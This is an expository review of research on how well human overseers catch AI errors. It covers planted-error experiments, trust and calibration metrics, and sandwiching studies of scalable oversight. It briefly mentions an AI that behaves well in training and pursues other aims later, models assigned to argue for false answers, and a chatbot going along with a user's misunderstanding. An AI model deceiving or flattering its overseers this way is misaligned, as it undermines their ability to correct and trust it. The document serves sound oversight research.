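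Experience deserves some weight, but 20 cases is a small sample. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will get between 13 and 19 of them right about 95% of the time. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same speed-dating task in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, and they warn that people may rely too heavily on accuracy observed in so few trials. They also showed participants the model's confidence in each prediction. This affected how likely people thought the model was to be right but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it, whereas stated and observed accuracy did affect whether they followed it. Relying on overall accuracy doesn't help people catch errors, because it can't show which answers are wrong.

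Seeing more cases doesn't always improve people's calibration. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Different groups received different introductions to the AI, one of which explained that small changes to a photograph could alter its result. Participants did not become better calibrated as they went along. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's accuracy on that person's cases, which would vary with the cases even if everyone gave the same ratings. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%.

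Even an accurate probability for each case may not change what people do. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gave people a model's estimate of the chance of rain or of loan repayment. Participants said how likely they were to cancel an outing or approve the loan, and saw the real outcome after each of 20 cases. Correcting the model's probabilities to match how often the event happened was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with them.

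A further adjustment for the way people perceive probabilities did help. Prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If people react to 90% as though it were 80%, the system would display 90% when the true chance was 80%. Decisions then followed the predictions more closely, which is an advantage only when the predictions are good, but participants did not report more trust in the model. The result creates an awkward choice for designers, since the number that people acted on most consistently was no longer the true probability.

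Some researchers make the stated figure too high on purpose. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted 47 participants to start out relying on an AI that predicted whether students would pass a class. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and chose 15 practice cases on which this was true. In the 36 test cases, its accuracy was 58.3%. Part of the drop came from eight correct predictions that the researchers reversed. They limited the reversals because participants who saw too many obvious mistakes might have stopped trusting the AI.

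Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with about 10% of the other 28 predictions. The figures imply that seven of those 28 were also wrong, through the model's own mistakes. Even if every disagreement had been on those seven, participants would have caught only about 40% of them. An overall catch rate would have hidden this difference between the reversed predictions and the model's own mistakes. The reversed predictions were probably easier to spot because they came from cases the model had originally got right, and participants had practised on similar cases.

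### Feedback, deception and debriefing

Revealing the correct answer after every question, as Li and Steyvers did, lets participants learn. It also reveals the advisor's error rate, and a participant who discovers an error on the third question may treat the rest of the session differently. Anthis and colleagues avoided this by hiding the results of participants' own attempts until the end. Yin and colleagues gave one summary halfway through so that they could compare behaviour before and after it. Feedback after every answer suits a study of how trust develops, but withholding it is better for estimating how many errors someone would catch in a job where people rarely find out the correct answer.

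Almost all of these experiments keep something from participants, because pointing out the errors would make it impossible to test whether people notice them. Researchers have nevertheless gone to some trouble to avoid telling participants anything false. Yin and colleagues built four real models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 earlier cases, and picked test cases on which all four made the same predictions. Each group therefore read a true statement about a real model. Rastogi and colleagues gave a figure of 85%, which was true of the practice cases, but the model's accuracy on the full set from which they picked those cases was 70.8%. They defend the gap as realistic because a system can perform worse in use than in testing, but participants had every reason to take the figure as a fair description of the AI.

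Li and Steyvers went further and asked people to watch dots that held no answer. This did little harm, since people were unlikely to act on a false belief about coloured dots, but they might act on wrong answers about medicine or law. Feedback can also be false. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues told people they had missed targets when there had been none. This made them better at detecting real targets.

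The usual remedy is debriefing, in which researchers explain after the session what they concealed and why. Anthis and colleagues and Ventura and colleagues both debriefed their participants. When an experiment has planted false claims that participants might remember and use, researchers should give them the correct answers rather than just say that some answers were wrong. Debriefing can make later studies less realistic, because people who take part in many online studies may come to expect planted errors and look harder for them than they would at work.

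### Fake threats in airport luggage

Airport screeners see very few real weapons, so airports have long planted fake ones in their real work. A system called threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes a library of tens of thousands of images that can appear in any bag at any time. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one, and the system records the share they find.

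Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at many European airports whose results fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. GAO, Congress's auditing office, reports in *Aviation Security* that US screeners who miss a secret monthly target also need remedial training. GAO also found that airports were not sending all their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software.

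At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. Fifty-one screeners also assessed whether 600 of the images were convincing. They judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% of those on bags. The raters knew that every image contained a fake and were looking for flaws, so screeners on duty may notice fewer flaws. Still, a screener who learns to recognise the fakes could have an excellent record and be no better at finding real weapons.

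Planted items can also improve performance, mostly by making targets less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. In some sessions they planted 50 extra images and gave feedback on them, raising the overall share of images with a target to as much as 25%. In these sessions, students found more of the Ts in the original 250 images, with no significant rise in false alarms. When the target could be a T or an O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted images. Eye tracking showed that people had begun looking towards shapes resembling the more frequent target.

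Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in a simulated screening task, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

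An employer could plant known errors in the AI output its staff check, to see whether they are paying attention. If Becker and colleagues' results hold for such work, this would make staff more alert mainly to errors like the planted ones, so they could catch more of those while still missing other kinds.

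## Scoring an overseer's trust against the truth

Planted errors let researchers check every decision an overseer makes, but researchers still have to choose among many ways to score those decisions. The same overseer can do well on some measures and badly on others.

In a hypothetical test, an overseer answers 100 two-choice questions with help from an advisor that is right on 80 of them. The overseer accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the overseer is correct on 72 + 5 = 77 questions, three points below the deference baseline of 80%.

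### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

The simplest measures count the two kinds of mistake separately:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers given = 15 / 20 = 75%

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / right answers given = 8 / 80 = 10%

On two-choice questions, the catch rate is 100% minus the over-reliance rate, which gives 25% here. With more options, it can be lower, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

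Some researchers report only how often people agree with the advisor (87% in the example), but agreement can change without accuracy improving. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong. Highlighting the AI's most uncertain words made people agree with it more but did not reliably improve their accuracy.

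The over-reliance rate can also include mistakes the person would have made without the advice. Suppose the overseer in the example wrote down an answer to each question before seeing the advice.

| | Advisor right (80) | Advisor wrong (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer right before advice | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Overseer right after advice | 72 | 5 | 77 |

If the overseer never changed an answer that the advisor had confirmed, they had already chosen 12 of the 15 wrong answers they accepted. In the other three cases, they gave up a right answer for the advisor's wrong one. The advisor contradicted them on 36 questions. They switched to its answer in 20 of the 28 cases where it was right (71%) and three of the eight where it was wrong (38%). *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly measures how often people switch to right advice and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong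 advice.

People can look stubborn when counted this way. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. But asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer may make them more reluctant to change their minds, so these rates may not apply to an overseer who sees the AI's answer first.

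### Accuracy when the advisor is wrong and when it is right

Shi and colleagues write q0 for a person's accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong, and q1 for their accuracy on those it gets right. If the AI is right on a share a of the questions, then:

overall accuracy = a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0 = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.77

With an advisor that is right 80% of the time, a one-point rise in q1 offsets a four-point fall in q0. An overseer who accepted 77 of the 80 right answers and all 20 wrong ones would also score 77%, with a catch rate of zero. This trade-off gets steeper as the advisor improves, so overall accuracy becomes a weaker measure of whether overseers catch its errors.

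Accuracy can even rise as the catch rate falls. In the table above, advice raised the overseer's score from 60% to 77% but lowered q0 from 40% to 25%. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with real assistants. Berger and colleagues found something similar when they compared ordinary AI advice with a system in which one person and the AI answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. The tie-breaking system was about 12 points less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but about 4.5 points more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

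A good advisor also makes it hard to tell people apart by their scores. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which job candidates may use AI. Its "AI floor" is the score a candidate would get by handing in the AI's own output, which is the same as the deference baseline. In the paper's model, this floor multiplies the information a question gives about the candidate by 1 − floor / P, where P is the candidate's chance of success. For a candidate with an 85% chance and a floor of 80%, the multiplier is about 0.06, so a test would need about 17 times as many questions to measure that person as well as it would with no floor.

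Shi and colleagues also measure how much a second opinion could add. Opportunity is the share of questions on which the person is right and the AI wrong, and risk is the share on which the person is wrong and the AI right. An oracle is an imaginary judge who always picks the right answer if either of them has it:

oracle accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity

gain over the better of the two = the smaller of opportunity and risk

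The advice makes the overseer in the example more accurate but less useful as a second opinion. Before advice, the overseer has an opportunity of 8%, and the oracle would score 88%. After advice, the opportunity is 5% and the risk is 8%, so the oracle scores 85%, five points more than the AI.

A large opportunity doesn't have to come from any skill. Someone who flipped a coin for every question would be right on about ten of the advisor's 20 errors, giving an opportunity of 10% and an oracle score of 90%. The oracle can exploit these lucky guesses only because it knows the answers. Shi and colleagues therefore also check whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes:

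excess joint error = share both get wrong − (share the person gets wrong × share the AI gets wrong)

This is zero for the coin-flipper. For the overseer, it rises from 0.04 before the advice to 0.10 afterward, because their mistakes match the advisor's more often.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer may have a low catch rate because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, or because they notice that some are doubtful and accept them anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting faint signals, distinguishes these two causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes monitoring an AI system as a task of this kind.

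The theory assumes that every answer makes a more or less convincing impression, and that right answers are more convincing on average. The overseer accepts any answer that is convincing enough. If H is the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.28 − 0.67 = 0.61

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2 = −0.98

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0.61 means right answers are on average 0.61 standard deviations more convincing than wrong ones. A negative criterion means the overseer leans towards accepting.

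Changing the criterion changes the catch rate without making the overseer any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, the overseer would catch 62% of the wrong answers but overturn 38% of the right ones, and would score 62%. The score is highest at a criterion of about −2.3, where the overseer accepts nearly everything, catches only about 2% of the errors and scores 80.1%, barely better than always agreeing. An overseer with this sensitivity can therefore barely improve on the advisor's accuracy at any criterion.

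The best criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best criterion here is zero. An overseer who scores 62% may then do the job better than one who scores 80%.

These figures are imprecise because only 20 of the answers were wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about −0.1 to 1.3, so the true value could plausibly be zero. The formula also fails when someone accepts or rejects every answer, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half an answer to each count and one to each total. For someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them, this correction gives a sensitivity of 0.52, almost as high as the overseer's, because there were more right answers than wrong ones.

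The results also depend on which questions researchers include. Berger and colleagues include only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. On the 36 disagreements in the example, the overseer's sensitivity is 0.88 and the criterion is −0.12, which is close to neutral. The rates that Berger and colleagues report for their ten datasets imply a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63, so those participants were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and leaned towards rejecting advice that contradicted them.

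### Separating misplaced reliance from poor discrimination

When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they would have scored higher by following it every time, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet researchers who count the mistakes in these experiments often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this contradiction arises because the usual definition counts every wrong answer accepted as over-reliance, even if following the AI was sensible given what the person knew.

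They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. In the example this is 23 out of 36, or 64%. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer. In the example it is 80.
- The benchmark is the best score a perfectly rational person could expect from choosing between the two answers with the information available. If that information always revealed which answer was right, the benchmark would be 52 + 36 = 88.
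- The "mis-reliant" benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did. In the example, such a person would follow it on 23 questions where it was right and keep their own answer on the other 13, of which eight were right. They would score 52 + 23 + 8 = 83.

The benchmark is eight points above the baseline, and Guo and colleagues use this difference as their unit:

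reliance loss = (88 − 83) / 8 = 0.63

discrimination loss = (83 − 77) / 8 = 0.75

The overseer fell 11 points short of the benchmark, losing five by following the advisor too rarely and six by following it on the wrong questions. A perfectly informed person would have followed the advisor in 28 of the 36 disagreements, or 78%. The overseer followed it less often than that, and so by this definition under-relied on it, despite accepting 75% of its wrong answers.

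The right remedy depends on the kind of error. Telling people how accurate the AI is may help if they follow it too rarely or too often, but if they follow it on the wrong questions, they need clues about which answers to doubt. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely too much on an AI's answers to law-school admission questions. People did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all of their loss came from poor discrimination between the questions on which they should have followed the AI and those on which they shouldn't.

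In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by considering their own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

The method's weak point is its benchmark, because researchers rarely know how much a perfectly rational person could have worked out. The 88 in the example is right only if every question contained enough clues to show whether the advisor was right. If nothing distinguished the advisor's errors from its right answers, the benchmark would be 80, the same as the baseline, and nobody could have expected to beat the advisor. Guo and colleagues used a generous benchmark like the 88, then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious one, and found that their conclusions held.

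### Calibration error and the Brier score

The measures so far use only what people decided. If people also report how confident they are in their final answers, researchers can check that confidence against how often they were right. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − mean confidence|

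If the overseer in the example reports 90% confidence every time, all 100 answers fall into one bin and the error is |77 − 90| = 13 points. An overseer who always reported 64% would also have an error of 13 points, but from underconfidence, so researchers need to report the direction as well. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used bins ten points wide and found that their judges were overconfident when they reported at least 90% confidence. Small samples make the error look larger. If a perfectly calibrated person's 100 answers were spread evenly over five such bins, chance alone would produce an average error of about seven points.

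The Brier score, which meteorologists first used to grade weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The outcome counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. For the overseer it is:

0.77 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.23 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.194

It can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.017 − 0 + 0.177

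Calibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across confidence levels, and is zero for someone who always reports the same confidence. Uncertainty is the share of answers that were right multiplied by the share that were wrong.

| Overseer | Calibration error | Brier score | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 13 points | 0.194 | 5 |
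| Always says 77% | 0 | 0.177 | 5 |
| Says 95% on 60 answers (57 right) and 50% on 40 (20 right) | 0 | 0.129 | 5 |
| Accepts every answer and always says 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |

Three of the four overseers are perfectly calibrated, including the one who catches nothing. That overseer also has a better Brier score than the second, who catches five errors, because blind agreement gives more right answers. The third overseer catches no more errors than the first two, but a colleague can tell from their confidence which 40 answers to check again. This makes resolution the most useful part of the Brier score for oversight.

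*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can sometimes help people more than a more accurate one, if its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The change in log-odds

Confidence at the end doesn't show how much of it came from the advisor. To find out, researchers can ask how likely the advisor's answer is to be right before (p₀) and after (p₁) the person learns what the advisor said:

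change in log-odds = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

Log-odds are useful because under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the same evidence shifts them by the same amount whatever the person believed beforehand. If an advisor is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the person's, its answer should add log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to the person's log-odds for that answer. That takes someone from 50% confidence to 80%, or from 30% to 63%.

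Suppose the overseer in the example starts at 50% on every question and ends 90% sure of their choice. Each answer they accept adds 2.20 and each one they reject subtracts 2.20. The average change is +1.76 when the advisor is right and +1.10 when it is wrong. A perfect overseer would have a negative average for wrong advice, so combining the two averages into one figure would hide the failure. Extreme probabilities also have a large effect. Going from 99% to 99.9% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%, and a claim of certainty gives an infinite value.

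People can update too much or too little on the same advice, depending on what they believed beforehand. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI said "more likely over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. When participants had put the chance at 10% or less, this verdict raised their average belief from 2.5% to 32%, though Bayes' rule gives only about 7%. When they had put it between 40% and 50%, their average belief rose by only about eight points, though Bayes' rule would raise a 45% belief by about 24 points, to 69%.

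They therefore seem to have reacted too much when they were sure and too little when they weren't. But their first judgements were right only 62% of the time, so many of those who gave a very low figure were probably overconfident, and a large correction may have been reasonable.

A related measure suits experiments in which an AI argues for an assigned answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, have the AI argue for the true answer and then for the false one, and record the probability that the judge gives to the answer it is defending:

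agent score difference = log(probability when it argues for the truth) − log(probability when it argues for the falsehood)

If the judge believes the honest AI with 80% probability and the lying one with 60%, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is 0.29. A judge who believes every argument equally gets zero. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer this measure to the judge's accuracy, because a judge who trusted an AI completely would be very accurate as long as the AI mostly told the truth. Their measure depends on the AI lying as skillfully when instructed to as it would for its own reasons.

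### Paying for honest confidence

All the measures based on confidence depend on people reporting what they believe, and a badly chosen payment rule gives them a reason not to. Suppose people earn their stated confidence in cents if they are right, and 100 cents minus that amount if they are wrong. Someone who is 77% sure can expect 77 cents by claiming 100%, but only about 65 cents by reporting 77%.

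Under a proper scoring rule, people expect their best score when they report what they believe. With the Brier score, for example, someone who believes an answer has probability p and reports r expects a penalty of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r equals p. Michael and colleagues used another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and subtracted a small penalty for each extra round of discussion. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who is wrong at 99% confidence loses twice as many points as one who is wrong at 90%. The researchers paid judges by the hour and ranked them by average score, which works as an incentive only if judges care about their average. A judge who wanted only to come first might gamble on extreme answers.

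With money at stake, cautious people may also report figures closer to 50% to avoid a large penalty. Kovach and colleagues addressed this with a binarised scoring rule, in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed $6 prize. Under the standard version, someone who reports 90% has a 99% chance of winning if they are right and a 19% chance if they are wrong. The overseer in the example would win 80.6% of the time by always reporting 90%, and 82.3% by reporting 77%. Overstating their confidence by 13 points would therefore cost them about ten cents, which may be too little to notice. Kovach and colleagues also left the formula out of the instructions, because earlier research had found that explaining it in detail could make reports less honest. They told participants only that truthful answers gave them the best chance of the bonus.

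Becker–DeGroot–Marschak bidding uses a random draw instead. Anthis and colleagues used it to measure what people would pay for an AI tool, and it works for beliefs too. People state the percentage chance that their answer is right, and the computer draws a number between 0 and 100. If the draw is higher than their stated chance, they enter a lottery with the drawn number as the percentage chance of winning a prize. Otherwise they win the prize if their answer is right. If someone is 77% sure but claims 90%, a draw of 85 makes them bet on their own answer when they could have had a lottery with an 85% chance of winning. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* describes a simpler version in which people choose between betting on their own performance and entering a lottery with known odds. In either version, people who enjoy backing their own judgement may overstate their confidence.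 Kovach and colleagues also considered bidding impractical for an experiment that asked each person for 320 probabilities.

It is unclear whether these schemes are worth the extra effort online. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* compared a flat fee with a binarised scoring rule and a form of bidding, and found that people finished fastest with the flat fee. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of research by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that the complex schemes did not always produce better data than simply asking people what they believed.

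Even a scheme that gets people to report their trust honestly does not pay them to look for errors. Under the binarised rule, an overseer who accepts every answer and truthfully reports 80% wins 84% of the time, slightly more often than one who catches five errors and truthfully reports 77%. To reward people for checking, researchers have to pay extra for each error caught or use an advisor that is wrong more often.

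## Sandwiching experiments

Sandwiching experiments test a situation that worries AI safety researchers, in which the AI knows more than the person overseeing it. The idea comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), an essay by a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models. GPT-3 had been trained on far more text about illness than the people who answer health questions on Reddit had read, but by default it imitated those people instead of giving its best advice. Cotra asked how people who knew less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had it.

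### Cotra's proposal

The design needs a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. In Cotra's version, experts first train the model with their feedback to set the standard. Non-experts then try to train it equally well. For example, people who can't program might train a model to write code, or people who know no French and have only a dictionary might train one to translate it. They could use AI tools that explain technical terms, or divide a problem among many people, but they couldn't ask the experts. Cotra later agreed with a commenter that this training should completely exclude the experts and their data. A method that relied on them would be useless once the AI knew more than any expert.

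Bowman and colleagues describe the research as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try one approach after another until they are convinced that the model does the task well. The experts examine the result only at that point, comparing it with a model they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method and run the inner loop again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt without a verdict from experts. The experiment therefore tests both whether the non-experts succeed and whether they can tell when they have succeeded.

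One commenter on the essay doubted that this would work. A business owner who needs a contract doesn't know the law, and their lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter argued that people have had this problem for centuries and still have no good solution. Cotra accepted that sandwiching might need new ideas, but thought that trying it could help produce them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies a recent version of the same problem, in which a non-expert describes the software they want and a model writes its requirements. The measure of success is how closely non-expert supervision matches expert supervision in getting the model to do what the user intended.

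Cotra also conceded that the proposed projects were not designed to deal with an AI that behaves well in training and pursues other aims later. Cotra argued that milder forms of such deception would probably appear first and that researchers could study those. Another problem is that nobody can score the results once a model is better than every expert. Cotra expected that methods that had worked on several tasks, and for people at several skill levels, would probably keep working beyond that point. Sandwiching experiments can't test this directly, so it matters why a method works. If it works only because the overseers know things the model doesn't, it will fail as models improve.

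### Ten people and a chatbot

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first test of the proposal, using a simplified version. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Bowman and colleagues argued that success through conversation alone would be nearly as strong evidence as success in the full design.

Ten people hired through a data-labelling company took part, five on each of two tasks. One group answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a test covering subjects from high-school to professional level. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a test about short stories of around 5,000 words. The model received the whole story, which takes a person 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, so even capable readers were in the position of non-experts.

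Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current systems. Participants could question it however they liked and clear its memory to see whether it would give the same answer again. After each question, they rated their confidence and then saw the correct answer.

The researchers excluded one person from each group who, without help, scored higher than the model's best result and so did not count as a non-expert. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. The table covers the remaining eight. In its best condition, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times for each question, and a second model trained on human preferences chose which version to use. The combined vote gave more weight to more confident participants.

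| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model, best condition | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

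On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model did in its best condition. With 100 questions, the standard error of their score is between two and four points, so the gain is probably real for these participants. Four people per task are too few to show how well others would do.

Participants also became much more confident. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did, and their calibration error doubled. On QuALITY their confidence rose from 38% to 75%, but calibration improved because people working alone had been too unsure of themselves. Bowman and colleagues weighted five confidence levels equally when calculating this error, so a rarely chosen level could affect it as much as a common one. The most confident answers are easier to interpret. On 84 of the MMLU questions the combined vote reached 99% confidence,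 the highest possible, but only 81% of those answers were right.

The participants' notes describe sensible ways of questioning the model. On MMLU, they asked for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early on. They also presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the model's memory between questions. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. When corrected, the model could recover from a mistake, but it would also go along with a participant's misunderstanding.

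Bowman and colleagues did not think these results justified using plain conversation to oversee more capable systems. Revealing the answers had removed one of the hardest parts of the job, deciding when a method is reliable enough to use. Participants' accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions, so the feedback may not have taught them much. Excluding the two best performers made it harder to find cases where the model's help failed. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they couldn't check them. Multiple-choice questions are common online, so the model had probably learned from similar ones, and it may have had knowledge that ordinary questions did not bring out.

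### Answering what they knew

On MMLU, the model was hardly more capable than the people overseeing it. When asked directly, it scored the same as the average person working alone. A combined vote of the four unaided participants scored 66.0%, about the same as the model did in its best condition. Participants could therefore have gained a lot by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which is the strategy Recchia and colleagues suspect they used.

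A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows some of the answers and picks one of the four options at random on the rest. To score 57.2%, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they defer to the model instead of guessing on the other 57%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, they get another 33% of the questions right and score 76%. Participants scored 75.4%.

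The match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on questions people found hard, and people don't always know which of their answers are right. Even so, participants could have come close to their actual score without finding any flaw in what the model told them.

The shorter conversations before right answers on MMLU also fit this strategy, and participants did best when they sent the model no messages. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Participants in the repeat averaged 3.61 messages before a right answer and 5.80 before a wrong one. In both experiments, the pattern could also arise because harder questions led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers.

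On QuALITY, by contrast, participants sent about as many messages before a right answer (4.53 on average) as before a wrong one (4.54), and the repeat with the stronger model showed no significant difference either. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to participants having no knowledge of their own to rely on, because they hadn't had time to read the story. In the original QuALITY experiment, conversation length varied about as much as on MMLU, which counts against another possible explanation, that the time limit kept all the conversations to a similar length.

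The calculation above also predicts a lower score on QuALITY than the actual one, 72% against 76.8%, although the difference is small for 100 questions. QuALITY is therefore better evidence than MMLU that people can get reliable information from an unreliable model. However, participants could check the model's claims against the story, and an overseer assessing a medical or scientific claim may have no text to check it against.

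### Conversations about law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues next chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, they recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants gave their own answer first, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5 without using the internet. In the instructions, the researchers told them the model was usually right and passed on the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

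People got 55% right by themselves and 71% after talking to the model, significantly less than the model's own 75%. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a catch rate of 38%. The overall score implies that they also overturned about 18% of its right answers. The catch rate was only about twice the overturn rate, too low to beat the deference baseline. The 38% is also an overestimate, because it includes the 20 cases of leakage.

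Half of the participants could also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would make them less inclined to look only for support for one side. Those who saw the arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%. Those who did not see them scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. However, the planned comparison between the two groups showed no significant benefit from the arguments.

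The arguments helped on the questions that the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. People who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer overall, and a planned test found no sign that they had become better at matching how far they moved to whether the model was right. The arguments may simply have made people more sceptical, which in signal-detection terms is a change of criterion, not sensitivity. But if that were the whole explanation, one would expect people to lose accuracy on the questions the model got right, and there was no clear loss.

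Reading both sides also led to worse Brier scores (0.376 compared with 0.329). These figures appear to sum the squared errors on both options, so someone who always gave the model's answer a 75% chance would score 0.375. The group that hadn't seen the arguments trusted the model more confidently, which tended to improve their scores because the model was usually right. Recchia and colleagues warn that the result may not hold with a less accurate model. Judged by Brier scores alone, the arguments would look harmful, even though they helped people with the errors an overseer is there to catch.

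### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment gave people more time, more money and internet access. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, all of whom had already completed a shorter version of the task, to work through the 48 questions over several weeks. The freelancers stated a probability for each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after researching the question online. They were not allowed to use other AI tools for this research.

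Half of them also received GPT-4's research guidance. One Lojban question asked for the better translation of an English sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 had chosen the translation with *klaku* over the one with *krixa*, and its guidance was to look up both words before checking the grammar.

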